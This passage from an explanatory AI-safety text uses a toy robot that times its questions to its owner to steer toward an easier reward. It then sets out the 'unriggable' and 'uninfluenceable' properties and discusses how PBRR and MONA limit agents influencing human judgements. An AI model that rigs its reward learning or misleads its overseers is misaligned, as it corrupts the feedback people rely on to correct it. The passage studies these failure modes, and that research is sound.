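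For example, suppose a robot has to ask its owner which room to clean. It can earn 10 points for the kitchen, which is easy, or 2 for the attic. The owner says "kitchen" 90 per cent of the time in the morning and 10 per cent of the time in the evening. The robot expects $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.2$ points if it asks in the morning and 2.8 if it asks in the evening, so it asks in the morning regardless of the state of the rooms. It would even give up a point to make sure it could ask then. Yet whichever room the owner really wants clean, the robot would score one point more if it cleaned each room as often as it does under this plan but didn't give up the point.

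Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that rule out such behaviour. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to earn. It is *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns its reward by learning facts about the environment. The robot's process would be uninfluenceable if the right answer depended on which room was dirtier and the owner merely reported which one it was. Designers would then have to trust the owner to report this accurately at any time of day.

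In PBRR, each policy trains on a fixed reward and people compare its runs only afterwards. This reduces the incentive to influence them, because the policy gets no reward for changing their later judgements. MONA has a similar effect within a single run, since an action gets no credit for the approval of later actions. But PBRR keeps any reward that people don't object to, so if a policy happens to produce runs that mislead them, the correction will leave the mistaken reward in place and the next policy will train on it.
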